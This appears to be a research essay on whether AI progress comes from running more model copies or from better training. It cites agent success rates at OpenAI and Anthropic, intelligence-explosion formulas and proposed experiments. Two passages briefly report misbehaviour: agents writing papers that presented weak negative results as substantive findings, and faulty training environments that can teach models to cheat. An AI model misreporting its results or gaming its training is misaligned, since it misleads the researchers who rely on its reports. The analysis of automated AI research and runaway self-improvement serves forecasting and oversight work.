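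### What a change of pace can show

The possible causes have different implications for the dispute between copies and training:

| Cause of the speed-up | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Large-scale reasoning RL | The training view, with part of the gain due to longer thinking |
| An unusually strong new model, such as Mythos | The training view |
| More or better human researchers | The training view |
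| AI assistance with research | The training view for users' tasks; possibly the copies view for work inside the laboratory |
| More tokens per agent in the tests | Longer thinking |
| More agents per task in the tests | The copies view |

AI assistance is the hardest cause to classify. Users get the results as a better model, but Anthropic's internal work may have sped up because it ran more copies or because each copy became a better assistant, and the index would rise faster in either case.

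Fully explaining the speed-up would still leave most of the progress since March 2024 unexplained. According to dprkay, METR's new trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an old pace of about 15. At those rates, Anthropic's models gained about 24 points between March 2024 and October 2025 and another 29 in the following year. If AI assistance caused 80% of the speed-up throughout that year, it added 11 points, about a fifth of the 53-point rise since March 2024. That share is probably an overestimate, since METR thinks other causes mattered more at the start.

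Steadily increasing the number of copies can raise scores every year without speeding up progress. Suppose a company tests each year's model with ten times as many copies as the year before, and each tenfold increase adds 6 points to a capability index. If better training adds another 9 points a year, the index rises by 15 points every year, and the extra copies supply 40% of the gain. If a new training method then adds another 15 points a year, it explains the whole speed-up, but the extra copies still supply 6 of the 30 points gained each year.

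## Whether more copies doing AI research produce better models

AI assistance with research is the one cause of faster progress that can be credited both to running more copies and to training better models. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 agents for a month, they find a better way to filter training data, and the laboratory uses it to train its next model. Without the agents, the laboratory would have found the method later or not at all, so running the copies improved the next model through its training.

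How often more copies doing AI research produce better models depends on several steps. The copies have to finish useful work, which has to lead to more or better experiments. The experiments have to produce findings, and the findings have to improve a model that may take months to train. Some of the extra effort is wasted at every step.

### From agents to finished work

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November instalment puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at public prices, up from $1,500 a day in September. The top tenth of researchers by usage used at least $23,000 worth a day.

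A Russian news article on the November figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents' working time grew from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, where a workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16.

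Much of this work fails without human help. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work:

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
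| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Failures also take up researchers' time. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the increase in work came from running more copies and how much from better models. If agents worked 11 times as long in total and succeeded twice as often, they completed about 22 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, nearly four-fifths of that increase came from the extra agent time and the rest from higher success rates. But the two figures may cover different periods, and researchers changed the mix of tasks they gave agents. Researchers also had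 more reason to use agents once the agents got better, so training probably caused some of the increase in agent time.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures on who leads its research and development work. Claude carried out 1% of that work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. According to Naam, the company's chart shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of tasks but completing none fully autonomously. The rising share shows that people are delegating more, but it doesn't measure how many copies the work took or how much faster the research went.

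### From finished work to experiments

The most striking sign of waste comes from OpenAI's September data. Naam points out that token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent, which economists call an elasticity, is

log 1.6 / log 124 ≈ 0.1

With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the tokens adds about 7% to the number of experiments, and doubling the experiments takes about 1,000 times as many tokens.

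This number is only suggestive, partly because the two figures may cover different people or periods. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes the 124-fold increase as growth since December in the output of the typical research employee. OpenAI counts experiments per active experimenter, who may differ from the typical employee, and has tracked them since January 2025. Agents also may not account for the whole 1.6-fold increase in experiments, since Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the rise coincided with both greater use of agents and more compute.

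Tokens are also a poor measure of how much research labour was added. The typical researcher hardly used agents at the start of the year, so even modest use would have looked like an enormous increase. A longer chain of thought also raises the token count without adding any copies. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If they had done almost nothing in December, and an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, total labour per researcher grew from 1 to 4.1, which gives an elasticity of 0.33. If an agent's workday is worth half as much, the elasticity is 0.5, the bottom of Ord's range for λ.

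The number of experiments may also understate the agents' contribution, because they wrote code, fixed bugs and checked results, which could have made each experiment more useful. But some of the extra experiments may have been ones nobody would have bothered to run before.

### From experiments to findings

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can both run experiments and answer research questions. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

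The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions much like the original authors', but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later raised, but over dozens of rounds the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

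More inference compute wouldn't obviously help an agent that stops with half its budget left. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode, which uses four agents by default, and saw nearly all the same failures. More independent attempts might eventually produce a good paper, but someone would have to recognise it, and the experts needed days to review each paper.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues had thought the agents could succeed at some things, and the median coauthor gave them a 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. MINT Research reports that nine of 11 coauthors surveyed beforehand did expect the agents to get stuck in loops of engineering errors, which never happened.

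Agents do better when the research goal is to improve a single score. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier experiments in which agents beat human results at making a small language model train faster and at using weaker models to train a stronger one. Agents worked in parallel on the second task. In both cases, a program could measure whether a change helped, so extra copies could try more ideas and keep the best.

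According to MINT Research, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with rewriting some of the low-level software that runs the model, which cut the cost of serving it by 20%. The same money then pays for 25% more use. This doesn't improve the model's answers, but OpenAI can afford to run more copies, including more copies that do research.

People still supplied most of the important ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Pretraining specialists said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

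### From findings to a better model

If the extra agents greatly increased the number of useful findings, OpenAI's models should be improving faster. The same article reports that the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The difference is small, and the two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods. The latest findings may also not have been used in a finished model yet.

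Findings may become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues describe this with a formula that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which includes algorithms, data and code. E is effective research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. A larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, and a larger λ means extra labour helps more. Chan and colleagues use β = 1.01 and λ = 1.40, so doubling the labour at a given level of software makes the software improve about 2.6 times as fast (2^1.40).

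Naam contrasts this with the experimental results of larger teams of agents. He says that Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, of the research organisation Forethought, assume a smaller effect in an illustrative model, where twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. The gap between these assumptions becomes very large with a large workforce. Chan and colleagues divide the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI could generate each day by about 500,000 tokens for a day of research. They conclude that its chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. That would increase the research workforce of a company with 2,000 researchers 10,000-fold.

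| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Twice the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tokens and experiments | 0.1 | 1.07 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| Ord, low end | 0.5 | 1.4 | 100 |
| Ord, high end | 0.7 | 1.6 | 630 |
| Davidson and Eth | 1 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.6 | 400,000 |

Chan and colleagues warn that such formulas may fail for very large amounts of labour, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They don't predict a 400,000-fold speed-up.

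### Two different numbers called λ

Ord's λ and Chan and colleagues' λ play the same mathematical role but measure different things. Ord's describes how much faster several copies of one model finish a task than a single copy does. Chan and colleagues' is an average of estimates for three areas of AI research, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area.

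Members of a research field can pursue separate projects, which could explain why a field's λ is higher than that of a team working on one problem. Separate projects don't easily explain a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that existing estimates may credit software research with gains that came from compute. The number of authors can also grow faster or slower than the amount of work done. Neither effect arises when someone times one agent against four on the same task.

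Chan and colleagues assume that, after full automation, research labour grows in proportion to software quality, because better software allows a company to run more or better AI researchers. Progress then speeds up only if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. With their values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, r is about 1.39. If λ is instead 0.6, the middle of Ord's range, and β is unchanged, r is about 0.6 and progress slows down, which would seem to refute the case for runaway progress.

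However, changing λ alone would be a mistake. If labour and software quality both grew at steady rates in the past, the formula implies that software quality grew λ/β times as fast as labour. Historical data of this kind are therefore evidence about the ratio, and a lower λ would have to come with a lower β. If λ is 0.6, β has to be about 0.43 to keep r at 1.39, and progress still speeds up.

Ord's figure for teams of agents would make an explosion slower without ruling it out. With Chan and colleagues' values, each doubling of software quality makes the pace of progress 31% faster, and the pace reaches ten times today's in about 17 months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.43, each doubling makes the pace only 12% faster, and reaching ten times today's takes about three years by the same method.

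The more important uncertainty is whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend well below 1. They consider the evidence suggestive at best because the data are weak and the models may not fit. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam calculates that the current feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

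Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs than in small ones, which can make r look too high. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025, then trains another in 2026 with better algorithms and three times as much compute. Getting the 2026 result with the old algorithms would have taken ten times the 2025 compute, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. With only the 2025 amount of compute, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a software-driven explosion, because compute hardly grows in that scenario.

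Davidson thinks the real effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. His example still shows how little room there is for error. On a logarithmic scale, going from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the measured progress by about a quarter, and the same reduction would lower an r of 1.39 to about 1.06.

### Experiments need chips and time

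More researchers can't run more experiments if the chips are already in use. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week and enough staff to design 100. If it adds agents that can design 10,000, it can still run only 100. The agents can help by choosing better experiments or finding ways to learn the same thing from smaller ones, but they also run on chips, which the lab then can't use for experiments.

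Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion requires research labour to substitute well enough for compute and AI to improve itself faster than new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this much. Small ones may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already predict some results of large runs from much smaller ones.

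OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute, which suggests that they find compute harder to spare than colleagues. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the headcount answer implies that agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive, because 60% of the people with agents would do as much as the whole team without them. This gain is close to the growth in experiments and far below the growth in tokens.

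Extra agents also can't easily shorten training. Chan and colleagues note that the longest runs can take three months or more. Suppose a laboratory needs six months of research and then three months of training for each new model. Even if agents did the research instantly, the laboratory could release a model every three months at best, three times as often as before. To release models 100 times as often, it would have to finish both research and training in less than three days.

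A company can get around this limit by continuing to improve the same model through post-training instead of starting again, or by using more efficient algorithms, which shorten the training needed to reach a given level of capability. Each new model could also be a bigger advance than the last. Nobody has good evidence on how much these methods can help.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

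Noam Brown thinks that AI could make AI research three times as fast, but that a hundredfold speed-up is unlikely soon. In the table above, a 10,000-fold increase in labour gives roughly a threefold speed-up with an exponent of 0.1 and a hundredfold speed-up with an exponent of 0.5, so the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the disputed elasticity.

Dwarkesh Patel expects much more from automated AI research. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research is "surprisingly similar" to the kind of mathematics at which models excel. Both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both have results that can be checked. In fields with checkable answers and thousands of rounds of practice, models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel estimates that an automated researcher would work day and night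 at ten times human speed, and so do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many reinforcement learning environments as exist today.

The comparison with mathematics works well for problems such as making a program run faster, where a test takes minutes and gives a clear result. It works less well for a new training method, because the only conclusive test may be a large and expensive training run. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also had trouble deciding what to test and when to give up, and a verifier doesn't make those decisions for them. An automated researcher that works 50 times as much might therefore spend most of its time waiting for experiments or pursuing poor ideas.

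Of the ways Patel describes for more copies to produce better models, building environments is the most direct. Developers can use each good environment to train the next model, and agents could build many at once without waiting for a large training run. But OpenAI's agents have a success rate of 29% at building environments for training and evaluation, which makes it one of the jobs they do worst. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat, so someone also has to check environments that look finished for mistakes.

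## Measurements that would separate the two explanations

AISI has varied the model and the token budget, and Anthropic has varied the number of agents running on Opus 5.5. No published experiment seems to have varied all three together on hard problems, and the dispute depends on how they interact.

### Crossing models, team sizes and budgets

One version of such an experiment would use:

- three successive models from one laboratory, plus a version of the oldest that the laboratory has retrained for teamwork
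- teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents, all with the newest scaffold
- total budgets of 1%, 10% and 100% of what a skilled person would cost for the same task
- 20 problems that take such a person about a week, have answers a program can check and appear in no model's training data
- three runs of every combination, to allow for luck

At $150 an hour, a week of a person's work costs $6,000, so a team would have $60, $600 or $6,000 to spend. The 720 runs at each budget would cost about $4.8 million in total, not counting the retraining. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million output tokens, one agent working at the pace of the Navier–Stokes run would take 34 days to spend $6,000 on output tokens, and 100 agents would take eight hours.

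Tying budgets to human cost separates longer thinking from longer tasks, a distinction that Redwood Research draws. Each budget also needs separate runs. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who expects to work for a day, so the first $600 of a $6,000 run isn't a fair test of a $600 budget.

The old model gets the newest scaffold so that a gain from better software isn't mistaken for a gain from the newer model. The old model may still lack the training to use that scaffold well. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent systems of the time relied on elaborate prompts, whereas OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents. The comparison therefore includes the version of the old model retrained for teamwork. If a team of these retrained agents does as well as a team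 running on the new model, the old model lacked only teamwork, but if the retrained team still falls far behind, the old model lacked general ability.

The choice of tasks could also determine the outcome. MIRI found that smaller models benefit more from extra inference on easy tasks, so a test made up of easy tasks would make many copies of an old model look better than they are.

For every combination, the experimenters should report how many hours the agents took to reach a given score and which problems they ever solved. Toby Ord's estimates, reported in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), imply that ten agents sharing a fixed budget do only as well as one agent with 30% to 50% of it. A team that beat a single agent on the same budget would be gaining something from its organisation that Ord's figures don't capture.

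One could use all these results to divide the credit between better models and more copies in both orders, as in the invented two-by-two example, and see how much the split depends on the budget.

### The missing Navier–Stokes runs

OpenAI could test the most famous case by repeating the run with 1,000 agents on the same model, and again with 10,000 agents on GPT-6 Astra. With 1,000 agents, the run would take about four days under Amdahl's law with 1% sequential work, or up to 18 days under Ord's estimate. At the original pace and GPT-6 Astra's public price, four days would cost about $700,000 and 18 days about $3.2 million. The run with GPT-6 Astra would cost about as much as the original, $6.5 million.

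The proof is now public, so OpenAI would have to use weights it saved before the announcement and a copy of the internet from the same time. It would also have to decide how to handle the help its staff gave, because if staff passed ideas between groups in one run but not in another, the runs would differ in more than the number of agents.

Testing on one problem also gives only a yes or a no. If GPT-6 Astra failed once, it might have been unlucky, and repeating a $6.5 million run ten times is a lot to spend on deciding between the two explanations. We would learn more for the same money from a set of smaller problems that the new model has already solved with a team, though this would not answer the question about Navier–Stokes itself.

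### Why one score no longer describes a model

Companies usually announce a model with one score on each benchmark. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that such scores obscure what a model can do, because performance rises with spending on longer thinking, scaffolds and teams of agents.

His main example is GPT-5.5. On No Priors, he says people first doubted it was much better than GPT-5.4 because the grid showed gains of only a few points on some benchmarks. But GPT-5.4 thought for much longer at its highest setting. With thinking time held equal, he says, the new model was a substantial improvement. The grid hid this gain from training because the older model used more inference compute. A gain from inference compute can just as easily look like a gain from training, since a company can run a model five times, let a judge pick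 the best answer and publish the higher score.

Testers used to avoid the problem by letting a model think until its score stopped rising. Brown says that recent models with a reasonable scaffold can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, which is too long to wait. He proposes that testers either fix a budget or plot performance against compute. They might also measure performance at small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones, although he says there has been little research on how well that works.

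The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* praises the ARC benchmarks for already plotting scores against cost or compute. This is a big improvement on a grid, but it doesn't settle the question of copies if the plot counts only total compute. One agent that thinks for 100 hours and 100 agents that think for one hour each can appear at the same point on the horizontal axis. Testers would have to draw a separate curve for each team size.

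### Ability as a function of spending

In July 2026, METR set out a family of measures based on such curves. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the score a person reaches for the same money. The spending should include experiments as well as the agent's tokens or the person's wages.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget b | s_A(b) | The usual benchmark result |
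| Cost of a fixed score c | s_A⁻¹(c) | The least an agent must spend to reach c |
| Human-equivalent spending | s_H⁻¹(s_A(b)) | What a person would need to match an agent that spent b |
| Expenditure saving | max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x] | The most money the agent can save |
| Expenditure horizon | sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)} | The largest budget at which the agent still matches a person |

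The expenditure horizon is the budget beyond which human work is the better buy. It assumes that agents do well with small budgets but run out of ideas sooner than people. If agents beat people at every budget, the horizon has no finite value and a different measure is needed, such as the ratio between agent and human costs for the same score.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. From interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, METR concluded that people now need about 16 hours for every 1% improvement. At $150 an hour that is roughly $2,500, so the human score, in per cent, is

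s_H(x) = x / 2,500

METR then let agents running on six models try to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. Opus 4.8 matched the human line up to $3,300, its expenditure horizon, where both had gained about 1.3%. By $10,000 a person would have gained 4%, while the agent's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the record. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR reran their solutions, the gains were noise, so their horizons were zero.

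The dollar values depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison between model generations is more useful here than the dollar values. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did not improve with extra spending, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars. This favours the training view on this task. But each run had only one agent, and most runs spent 70% to 90% of the money on GPU time for experiments, so the result provides little evidence about teams of agents.

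METR also offers a reason to expect little from more copies, even of an agent that beats a person at a cost of $1,000. It compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, and a second agent with the same reach finds none left. An experiment could test this by giving the best solution that Opus 4.8 found to fresh copies of Opus 4.8 with another $10,000, and separately to a newer model with the same amount. Ten such pairs would cost about $200,000.

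The newer model must not have seen later records during training. METR ran into this problem when it started agents from an older record and found that their training data included later solutions.

### What each view predicts

Those experiments concern copies that work on users' tasks. To study copies that do research, a laboratory could run a trial with 100 of its own researchers. Half would get ten times their usual allowance of agents for 60 working days, while everyone kept the same share of chips for experiments. Based on the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher used in October, the extra agents would cost about $65 million at public prices. Repeating the trial with later models would show whether laboratories are getting better at using research effort in parallel, which Epoch AI considers one of the missing facts.

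| Test | If copies drive the gains | If training does | Who could run it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, team sizes and budgets crossed | Teams of old agents come close to teams of new ones | One new agent beats teams of old ones and comes close to a team of new ones | A laboratory; AISI or METR without the retraining | $4.8 million, plus retraining |
| Old model retrained for teamwork | Its teams nearly catch up with the new model's | Its teams remain far behind | A laboratory, or anyone with an open model | Included above |
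| Navier–Stokes with 1,000 agents | No proof in 18 days | A proof, perhaps within days | OpenAI | $0.7 million to $3.2 million |
| Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents on GPT-6 Astra | A proof | No proof | OpenAI | $6.5 million |
| A second $10,000 on NanoGPT | Fresh copies of the same model find more | Only the newer model finds much more | METR or a university | $200,000 |
| Ten times the agents for half the researchers | Many more useful findings | Little change until a better model arrives | A laboratory | $65 million |

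The predictions describe strong versions of each view, and mixed results are likely. For example, if 1,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof and 10,000 agents on GPT-6 Astra found it too, the problem would have been easier than either side supposed.

### Compute shares, prices and impressions

Without these experiments, people often argue from how laboratories spend their compute. Anthropic published some figures in September 2026. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI carried out. These figures don't show how the compute was divided among training, experiments and inference. Anthropic also warns that compute is an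 imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time but little compute.

Even a complete breakdown wouldn't reveal what caused the gains. How much an input adds depends on how strongly performance responds to it and on how much it grew:

gain = a × log(growth in training compute) + b × log(growth in inference compute)

Suppose a laboratory uses 70% of its compute for training and 30% for inference, and that a and b are also 0.7 and 0.3. If training compute doubles while inference compute grows 20-fold, inference supplies 65% of the gain from 30% of the compute. It supplies none of the gain if inference compute doesn't grow. There is also no reason for a and b to match the compute shares, because laboratories run much of their inference to serve customers rather than to improve results. Training and inference also overlap, since a laboratory would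 normally count the copies that run during RL as training.

thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published new data on how the perplexity of its pretraining improved over time, and has asked other laboratories to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is like guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Letting a model think longer or running more copies of it doesn't change its perplexity, so the data could show whether progress in pretraining sped up. They can't show how much the improvement raised benchmark scores, and they leave out post-training.

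Release notes and prices are weaker evidence. Companies choose which scores to publish in release notes, and the settings often differ between models, as with GPT-5.5. A team of agents may cost four times as much as one agent, but customers may be paying for speed, and a company can change its prices without changing the model.

User experience is useful evidence because people try models on their own work. Brown tests each new model by asking it to write poker programs. He told No Priors that early models could do almost nothing, that GPT-5.2 helped him write a program for one stage of the game about five times faster than he could have alone, and that GPT-5.5 could do it almost unaided. Because the same person gave each model the same kind of job, the comparison roughly isolates the effect of the model. But it is one OpenAI employee's impression, and the software around the models probably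 changed too.

With most products, users can't separate the causes. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick describes a personal agent that noticed he had put the wrong project number in an email about a permit. He isn't sure how it spotted the mistake. The explanation might be a better model, a second agent checking his mail, or software that gave one agent access to more of his files.

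### Naam's natural experiment

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (19 October 2026), Ramez Naam announces predictions about a natural experiment, a comparison that uses a change someone made for other reasons. He wants to use data that Anthropic has already released. Nobody appears to have published an outcome yet.

Naam expects more agents to help with searching through possible settings for an AI system, but much less with finding new concepts. METR's NanoGPT runs fit that expectation, since the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but those runs used single agents. Naam would have to revise his view if larger teams of agents repeatedly made conceptual advances that a single agent running the same model never made with as much total compute.

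Anthropic's company-wide figures can't easily separate the two explanations, because its agents became more numerous and more capable over the same months. A cleaner comparison would cover a period when the number of agents rose but the model stayed the same, and would count the findings that held up when checked. Anthropic plans to keep publishing measurements of its research, but so far it has reported the number of agents only once, at 30,000, with no matching count of what they discovered.
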